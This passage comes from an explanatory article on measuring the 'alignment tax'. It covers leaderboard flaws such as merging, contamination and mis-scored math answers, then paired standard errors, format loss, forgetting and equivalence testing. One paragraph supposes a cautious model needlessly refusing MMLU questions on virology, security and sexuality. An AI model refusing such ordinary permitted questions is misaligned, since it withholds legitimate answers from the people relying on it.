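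The three models also had almost the same scores on ARC and HellaSwag, and differed by no more than one or two questions on each of the three tests. They were probably close relatives. Model merging can produce models like this. A developer takes several fine-tunes of the same base model and combines their parameters, for example as a weighted average:

θ_merged = w₁ · θ₁ + w₂ · θ₂ + … + w_n · θ_n

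Merging needs no training, so a developer can quickly try many sets of weights and keep the one with the highest leaderboard score. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that this selection, repeated across thousands of models, could explain the excess. If so, the developers need not have trained on any test questions. They would have picked the best of many attempts, using each result to decide what to try next. Yang and Chen's correction covers a fixed set of attempts but not a search in which earlier scores guide later attempts.

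A merge may also combine models trained with SFT, DPO and other methods, in which case its rank can't be credited to any one method.

Fine-tunes may also inherit contamination from their base model, so part of a high score may predate the fine-tuning. Dekoninck and colleagues estimated that contamination inflated the GSM8K score of Mistral 7B, one of the most popular base models on the leaderboard, by about eight points. Fine-tunes of the same base would share this inflation, so it would distort comparisons among them less than comparisons between models with different bases.

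Private test questions would make much of this harder. *Challenging Human-Level Models* mentions that the companies Vals.AI and Scale AI took this approach with their own leaderboards. But it also stops outsiders from checking the questions or the answer key.

### Correct answers marked as wrong

Users reported that the leaderboard's scoring program was rejecting correct answers to mathematics problems, and Hugging Face published corrected scores in February 2025. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes failures at each step of the marking:

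1. The program looked for the answer in a fixed sentence that models were supposed to copy from the worked examples. It often found nothing if a model introduced its answer differently or put it in a box, as mathematicians do in typeset solutions.
2. It converted the answer into a mathematical expression. This failed for many intervals, matrices and percentages.
3. It compared the expression with the answer key. It did not accept 0.333333 for 1/3, or "k = 1" for 1.

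Hugging Face replaced the program and re-evaluated all 3,751 models then on the second version of the leaderboard. On average, models were credited with 61 more of the 1,324 problems, which raised their scores by 4.66 points. The gains were uneven. Scores more than doubled for the Qwen family and almost tripled for DeepSeek's models, which usually put their answers in boxes. The top 20 on MATH changed almost completely. In the overall ranking, the first four places stayed the same, but many models rose by 200 places or more.

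tairc, in *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, points out that neither the models nor the questions had changed, and also cautions that the episode doesn't prove leaderboards useless. The old scores did contain information about how well models followed the required format. They were just a poor measure of mathematics, which is what the column claimed to report.

This fault is worse than random error for comparisons of training methods. How a model presents its answers depends on the examples it was trained on, so two fine-tunes of the same base model could have scored very differently despite having the same mathematical ability. If one of them lost 30 points on MATH this way, its six-test average would have fallen by five. More questions or repeated training runs would not have corrected the difference, because the program would have rejected the same kind of answer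 every time. Jin and colleagues also warn that part of a gain on MATH may come from better instruction following.

### What TruthfulQA added to the average

Of the tests in the leaderboard's first version, TruthfulQA was the most closely related to alignment. It has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and superstition, written so that people who hold a common misconception would answer them wrongly. An invented example in the same style is "Can you see the Great Wall of China from the Moon?" A model trained to imitate web text may give the popular answer because that answer appeared so often in its training data, even if the correct one appeared there too.

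The full test has models write their own answers, which people or trained classifiers then judge. The leaderboard used a cheaper form in which the model writes nothing. Each question comes with several true and several false answers, and the software calculates how probable the model finds the text of each. The score for a question is

P(true answers) / [P(true answers) + P(false answers)]

where each P is the sum of the probabilities for that group. Suppose the true answers about the Great Wall have a combined probability of 0.03 and the false ones 0.07. The model scores 30%. If fine-tuning lowers the false answers to 0.03 and leaves the true ones alone, the score rises to 50%, although the model is no more likely than before to give any of the listed true answers.

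TruthfulQA measures whether a model favors accurate statements over popular errors, which is part of honesty. It doesn't measure whether the model admits ignorance in a conversation, invents sources, abandons a correct answer when the user objects, or refuses harmful requests. Scores also depend partly on knowledge, since a model can't reject a misconception without some evidence that it is false. This is one reason scores rise with general capability among models built on different base models.

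TruthfulQA had an unusually large influence on the ranking of siblings. A 10-point gain on it added 1.67 points to the six-test average, which by the rough estimate above is more than 20 times the median gap between neighbours. A fine-tune with that gain could lose almost two points on each of the other five tests and still rise in the ranking. Because the tests had equal weights, one TruthfulQA question affected the average as much as 17 MMLU questions.

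Preference training often produces gains of this size. In the SPIN experiment, DPO raised the TruthfulQA score by 11.5 points over the SFT model, and this gain accounted for 1.9 of the 3.2 points that DPO added to the average. If scores on the leaderboard's form of the test had varied as much among Ivison and colleagues' 14 sibling models as scores on the written form did, TruthfulQA would have moved the models' averages by up to 2.4 points and MMLU by less than 0.2. The ranking could therefore reflect one effect of alignment training, but readers could not tell from the average alone whether a model had risen because of TruthfulQA, GSM8K or something else.

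The second version dropped TruthfulQA. IFEval became the test closest to alignment, and none of the six was designed to measure honesty or safety.

### What the ranking could support

The leaderboard was most useful for choosing a base model. On MMLU-Pro, the four base models in Jin and colleagues' table were up to 20 points apart, and their instruction-tuned versions were still up to 14 points apart. These gaps are much larger than the usual effects of fine-tuning on this test, and they are between averages over many fine-tunes, so one lucky or contaminated model has little influence. A developer would have done better to compare these averages than to copy the base of the top-ranked model. Jin and colleagues suggest prioritizing tests of general ability such as MMLU-Pro and BBH, where gains are less likely to reflect narrow adaptation to a test.

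Contamination can still affect this choice. Dekoninck and colleagues found that Yi 34B scored five to seven points too high on ARC and HellaSwag, and that Llama 3 70B scored almost seven points too high on ARC. A lead of that size on a single test would not be a good reason to choose one base model over another.

Readers could also compare siblings by filtering the models by base and looking at the six scores separately. Across 12 families of siblings in the first version, the typical correlation between two averages was about 0.7. That reduces the standard error of their difference to about 0.3 points, so a one-point gap was unlikely to come from the choice of questions alone. It could still come from a single lucky training run, private selection or the scoring program. A fall of several points on MMLU was a useful warning that training had damaged something, but a higher rank did not show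 that a developer had found a better way to align a model.

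## How to tell a real capability loss from a measurement effect

Suppose a developer aligns a model and its MMLU score falls from 65% to 64%. Studies that reported an alignment tax include many losses of about this size. Before calling the drop an alignment tax, the developer has to find out whether chance could have produced it and whether the model lost an ability or only stopped answering in the expected form. The drop may also be the net result of larger gains and losses, and something other than alignment may have caused it.

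### Sampling error

MMLU's questions are a sample of all the questions its compilers could have asked, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics for language model tests. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the variance of its mark is p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n, so the standard error of the score is

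SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a 65% score on 14,042 questions is √(0.65 · 0.35 / 14,042), or 0.40 points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is √(0.40² + 0.40²), or 0.57 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.1 points, so by this calculation chance could explain a one-point drop.

But the calculation treats the models as if they had answered different questions. In fact they answered the same ones, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Miller recommends a paired comparison, which takes this into account:

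SE_diff = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ · SE_A · SE_B)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' marks across the questions. With the correlations that Yang and Chen measured between sibling fine-tunes, the margins of error are:

| Test | Questions | Score | Correlation | Unpaired margin (points) | Paired margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 65% | 0.94 | ±1.1 | ±0.3 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 55% | 0.40 | ±3.8 | ±2.9 |

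With pairing, the one-point drop on MMLU is about seven standard errors from zero. The same drop on GSM8K could easily be due to chance even with pairing, because the test is much shorter and sibling models agree less on which problems they can solve. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, warns that a two-point gap on a few thousand questions is often noise.

The paired comparison can also be done by counting questions. Only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong affect the difference in score. If the second model lost L questions and gained G, its score changed by (G − L)/n, with a standard error of about √(L + G)/n. A correlation of 0.94 means the models differ on about 380 MMLU questions. A one-point drop is a net loss of 140 questions, so the model lost about 260 and gained about 120. If losses and gains had been equally likely, their counts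 would typically differ by about 20.

A developer who has kept both models' answers can do this count in minutes, but readers can't do it from the two published averages alone, so Miller asks researchers to publish the paired standard error and the correlation. A base model and its chat version may agree much less than two sibling models do, but even with a correlation of 0.5, the paired margin on MMLU would be 0.8 points.

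These formulas assume that the questions are independent, but on reading tests several questions often share a passage. DROP, for example, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that allowing for this raised the standard error of one model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points. If the standard error of GPT-3's 7.5-point loss on DROP after PPO was similar, that loss would still be too large to explain by chance, but a two-point loss could be due to chance.

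*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If that were true of the paired MMLU calculation, the correct margin would be 0.5 to 0.7 points, which is still smaller than the drop.

When a model writes out its answers, random variation in what it writes adds further error to its score. Miller recommends sampling several answers to each question and averaging the marks. In his example of a 198-question test, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference researchers can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. He advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls the randomness, just to get steadier scores, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make the score depend even more on which questions are in the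 test.

### Variation between training runs

A paired comparison shows only that two particular models differ. A conclusion about the training method also has to allow for variation between repeated runs. If each run starts from the same model, the standard error of the method's average effect over r runs is

SE_total = √(SE_diff² + σ_run² / r)

where σ_run is the standard deviation between runs.

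Variation between training runs can affect GSM8K scores as much as the choice of questions. When Li trained 1.5-billion-parameter models three times with each of five methods, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.2 points for IPO to 1.8 for SimPO and KTO. Two DPO runs with a 3-billion-parameter model scored 16.5% and 12.4%. A standard deviation of 1.8 points between runs increases the margin of error for a single run on GSM8K from 2.9 points to 4.6.

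MMLU scores seem to vary less. The scores of the 14 DPO models that Ivison and colleagues trained had a standard deviation of about 0.25 points, even though each model used different data. At that value, the margin for a single run is about 0.6 points, so a one-point drop would still be evidence of a real effect. Scores might vary more between runs when training is more aggressive, so this estimate doesn't replace repeating the run.

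### Lost ability or lost format

A drop that chance can't explain may still come from the marking. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, shows how large this effect can be. Yuan took a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, used SFT to adapt it to questions about company filings, and then trained it with a variant of DPO. The experiment had eight runs with different seeds and three tasks, each with 160 questions:

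- In extraction, the model reads a passage and returns the company's stock ticker, the section of the filing and the date.
- In tool calling, it writes a structured command with the name of a tool and the information the tool needs.
- In routing, it replies with one of five labels that describe the request.

About halfway through the first run, strict marking put the model's extraction accuracy at 55%, down from 97.5% before DPO, mostly because it rejected answers such as "1" where the key had "Item 1". These made up 69 of the 72 errors. When Yuan accepted both forms, the score was 98%. Over all eight runs, this correction raised the average at this stage from 62% to 99%.

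Losing a format can still cause real problems. Software that looks up "Item 1" in a database will fail if it receives "1". A developer can fix that with one line of code or a clearer prompt, but neither would help a model that could no longer find the right section.

On routing, corrected marking did not remove the loss. Accuracy fell from 93.8% to 63.6% by the end of training. Yuan separated invalid labels from valid but wrong ones:

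| Stage of training | Correct (%) | Invalid label (%) | Wrong label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 20 of 180 steps | 85.2 | 0.1 | 14.8 |
| About halfway | 58.7 | 19.6 | 21.7 |
| End | 63.6 | 10.6 | 25.8 |

Many of the invalid labels were invented but followed the right style, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". Even if every one of them had stood for the correct choice, final accuracy would have been only 74%, about 20 points below the starting score. The table also shows that the two kinds of error need separate counts, because accuracy rose by five points in the second half of training only because the model produced fewer invalid labels, even though it chose the wrong valid label more often.

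The marking method can reverse a measured effect. Li marked GSM8K answers from 3-billion-parameter models both strictly, requiring the expected format, and flexibly, accepting the correct number anywhere in the response.

| Model | Strict (%) | Flexible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.7 | 62.9 |
| After SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 |
| After DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 |
| After SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 |

Li labels the first model "base", but it is one of the instruction-tuned Qwen models. It could evidently solve most of the problems, even though its strict score was below 11%. SFT raised the model's strict score by 7 points but lowered its flexible score by 19. The gap between the two scores shrank from 52 points to 26, mostly because the flexible score fell, although Li cites the smaller gap as evidence that SFT partly solved the formatting problem.

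Flexible marking can also be wrong. Li's 7-billion-parameter SimPO model scored 85.8% with the strict rule and 81.0% with the flexible one, so the flexible rule must have extracted the wrong number in at least about 5% of responses. Researchers should report both scores and read a sample of the responses on which the two rules disagree.

### Chat templates and refusals

The prompt can create an apparent loss in the same way. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had received further pretraining on code. These models seemed to have forgotten a great deal when prompted with a chat template, which adds the usual markers for each speaker's turn, but much less when prompted with worked examples. Many of their replies to the chat prompts put the answer inside code, where the marking program couldn't find it.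 Other models answered with a number when the options were numbers and the program expected a letter.

A developer can check for this by testing both models with both the worked examples and the chat template, which gives four scores. If the one-point drop appears with worked examples but not with the chat template, the model still has the knowledge, and users of the chat model will probably not notice a loss. If the drop appears with both, the prompt is a less likely explanation. Testing each model only with the prompt that suits it best is useful for choosing a product, but it mixes the effect of the training with the effect of the prompt.

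This remedy doesn't suit every test. Harmon and colleagues left tests of truthfulness and safety out of their comparison of base and tuned models because worked examples would bias the models' behaviour on those tests.

Refusals need to be counted separately from wrong answers, because both are marked as errors when a model has to write its answer. MMLU includes virology, computer security and human sexuality, on which a cautious model might refuse to answer. If it refused 1.5% of all the questions, or about 210, and would have answered 65% of them correctly, its score would fall by one point with no loss of knowledge. The drop would disappear if the developer instead scored the model by the probability it gives each answer letter. Needless refusals still make the model less useful, but the developer would correct them by changing the safety training, not by restoring lost facts.

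### What the average hides

A one-point drop on MMLU could mean that a model lost 140 correct answers and gained none, or that it lost 1,540 and gained 1,400. Harmon and colleagues argue that the second case matters even though the score is the same, because knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They compared models' answers to each question on 12 tests before and after nearly 30 kinds of further training.

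Some answers will change because the model was guessing. If a model guesses at random among k options when it doesn't know the answer, it gets (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions right by luck, where a is its accuracy. The share of questions it appears to lose by chance is then

F_chance = (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) · (1 − a_after)

Harmon and colleagues subtracted this from the share of questions each model lost. The expected share of chance gains is the same, so they subtracted it from the gains too. These are some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B, comparing the base model with Meta's instruction-tuned version:

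| Group of questions | Lost (%) | Gained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | 25.3 | 3.9 |
| Knowledge | 20.6 | 10.8 |
| Language | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| Logic | 10.9 | 17.0 |
| Science and technology | 5.9 | 15.1 |
| Mathematics | 7.3 | 19.3 |
| All groups | 10.8 | 11.4 |

The overall score changed by less than a point, but the tuned model did far worse on culture and far better on mathematics. Qwen2.5 32B showed a milder version of the same pattern. It lost 6.7% of all questions and gained 8.2%, but on culture questions it lost 15.2% and gained only 3.0%.

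The tests measure less than the group names suggest. "Culture" consists of two narrow tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films, so Llama's loss on culture is a loss on those two tasks. "Knowledge" includes a task about counting objects and a set of reading questions. Harmon and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may still contain the information behind an answer it no longer gives.

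The prompts also differed. The base models were given worked examples and answered MMLU questions without reasoning first, while the tuned models were given no examples and reasoned in writing. Some of the gain in mathematics probably comes from the written reasoning, and some of the losses may come from the missing examples.

Random sampling of answers can also create apparent changes. A model that gets a question right 70% of the time will be right on the first of two attempts and wrong on the second 21% of the time, with no training in between. The study provides a rough check on this noise with INTELLECT-2, which lost 1.3% of questions and gained 1.4% after reinforcement learning that seems to have left it almost unchanged. Noise on that scale can't explain Llama's changes, but INTELLECT-2 is a much stronger model, and a weaker one would probably answer less consistently. A better check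 is to run the same model twice and count the differences, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* proposes.

The correction for guessing doesn't work well for close siblings because it assumes that the two models guess independently, and siblings tend to make the same guesses. In the MMLU example, the model lost about 1.9% of the questions and gained 0.9%. Under the formula, chance alone should produce losses on 0.35/3 · 0.36, or 4.2%, of the questions. Subtracting that would leave no losses, although the paired comparison shows that the drop is real. For siblings, the uncorrected counts are more informative.

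Breaking the score down by subject can show where the losses are concentrated, but it also makes false alarms more likely. If nothing had changed and a developer tested each of MMLU's 57 subjects at the usual 5% level, about three would still show a significant difference. The developer should choose a few subjects in advance, such as those most likely to provoke refusals, or set a stricter threshold.

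A small drop in accuracy can also hide a large change in the model, because correct answers can become much less probable before the model starts getting them wrong. In Yuan's experiment, tool-calling accuracy fell by only 3.5 points, although the tokens of the correct answers became on average about a third as probable as before. In routing, they became about a quarter as probable, and accuracy fell by 30 points.

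### Why "not significant" does not mean "preserved"

A drop that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the test was too short to detect a loss. An equivalence test works like the drug trials with a margin: the researcher first chooses the largest acceptable change, δ, and then has to rule out anything larger. The usual procedure, called TOST (two one-sided tests), tests two claims:

1. The true change is a loss of δ or more.
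2. The true change is a gain of δ or more.

The researcher can conclude that the change lies within ±δ if two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, reject both the hypothesis that the change is −δ or lower and the hypothesis that it is +δ or higher. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and +δ.

The two kinds of test can give any combination of results. Here is a one-point drop on each benchmark, using the paired standard errors above, a single training run and a δ of two points:

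| Test | 90% interval (points) | Significant drop? | Equivalent within two points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −1.2 to −0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| GSM8K | −3.5 to +1.5 | No | Not shown |

The model did get worse on MMLU, but by an amount the developer had decided to accept. Its drop on GSM8K isn't statistically significant, though the true loss could be more than three points.

Yuan set δ at five points, or eight of the 160 questions, before the main experiment. To pass, a task needed two 90% intervals within ±5 points, one treating the training runs as the random sample and the other treating the questions as the random sample. At least seven of the eight runs also had to end within five points of the starting score.

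| Task | Change (points) | Interval across runs | Interval across questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | −0.6 | −2.1 to +1.0 | −1.8 to +0.9 | Equivalent |
| Tool calling | −3.5 | −4.6 to −2.5 | −5.3 to −2.0 | Equivalence not shown |
| Routing | −30.2 | −35.7 to −24.7 | −34.9 to −25.5 | Not equivalent |

Tool calling narrowly failed because the second interval reaches just beyond five points. Both intervals exclude zero, so the loss is real. The second interval is wider because the losses were concentrated in a few questions. Across the eight runs, the model lost 45 answers on only 17 questions, and five of those questions accounted for 28 of the losses. Another set of questions might have contained more or fewer like these, and more training runs would not show which.

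In the routing result, individual runs lost between 17 and 45 points. Developers who each relied on a single run would all have found a serious loss, but they would have disagreed about its size.

Yuan acknowledges that five points was a judgment rather than an established standard. It might suit a small model for a specialised job, but it would be far too generous for MMLU, where nearly every careful fine-tune in the earlier comparisons would pass. The two initial runs also informed the plan, and Yuan wrote the rule for accepting "1" as "Item 1" after seeing the apparent collapse in one of them. This is less of a concern because the six runs after Yuan finalised the plan gave the same results. However, no outside party recorded the plan's date, and Yuan made the code public only later.

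Passing the test also doesn't prove that extraction ability would survive in general. At least 81 of the 160 questions were about a company and filing section that also appeared in the preference data, and this familiarity may have helped the model maintain its performance.

### Whether alignment caused the drop

A developer choosing which model to release may only need to know that one version is worse. But to call the loss an alignment tax, the developer has to show that it comes from making the model behave better rather than from some other feature of the training run.

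Yuan's routing loss has several possible causes. The training combined the DPO loss with an SFT term that kept the preferred responses probable, and there was no run without that term. In about two thirds of the preference pairs, the preferred response was a detailed analysis of around 200 words, and the rejected one was about half as long, with figures, dates and references removed. The model could therefore have learned to prefer long answers, precise ones or both, and neither preference helps with a task that calls for a single label. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also started at its full value instead of rising gradually. This may partly explain why the routing score had already fallen by almost nine points after 20 steps.

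Yuan measured how the model learned the preferences and found that more than 96% of the growing gap between preferred and rejected responses came from making the rejected ones less probable. This shows where the gap came from, but it doesn't establish that the suppression damaged routing. Yuan declines to name a cause without further runs.

Each of the following control runs changes one feature and keeps the rest of the training the same:

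| Control run | Likely cause if the drop disappears |
|---|---|
| SFT on the preferred responses, for the same number of steps | The preference objective |
| The same objective with pairs unrelated to alignment, such as right and wrong sums | The alignment data |
| Preferred and rejected responses matched for length and format | The response style |
| A lower learning rate, or one that rises gradually | The training settings |
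| The same run without any added SFT term | The SFT term |

A control run is informative only if the model still learns the intended behaviour. With a very low learning rate, MMLU would not fall, but the model might not become more honest or safe either. The developer should therefore compare runs that scored about the same on a behavioural test. Yuan abandoned one planned experiment for a related reason. Limiting the gap between preferred and rejected responses would also have reduced the total training pressure, so the result could not have shown which change mattered.

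Causes can also work in combination, which a series of single changes may miss. Suppose a developer trains models with two objectives and two kinds of data and gets these invented changes in MMLU scores:

| Objective | Unrelated pairs (points) | Alignment pairs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| DPO | −0.5 | −1.0 |

DPO on the alignment pairs lowers the score by one point, and DPO on pairs unrelated to alignment lowers it by half a point. The alignment data therefore adds half a point of loss under DPO, but it adds only 0.1 points under SFT, so the extra loss seems to need both the alignment data and DPO.

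Confirming this would take repeated runs. With a standard deviation of 0.25 points between runs, the margin of error for the half-point difference between the two DPO models is about 0.7 points with one run of each and 0.4 with five. Five runs of each would be enough to detect the effect of the alignment data under DPO. Showing that this effect is larger than the one under SFT would take many more, because that comparison combines the errors of all four scores.

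An incomplete set of runs can leave the cause of a result uncertain. Li found that SimPO was the worst of five methods on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. The larger models were also trained with LoRA, so either size or LoRA could have caused the reversal. Li then trained 3-billion-parameter models both with LoRA and by adjusting all their parameters, found little difference, and concluded that size was responsible. But Li had no 7-billion-parameter models trained without LoRA, because the hardware couldn't handle them, so LoRA may still matter at that size.
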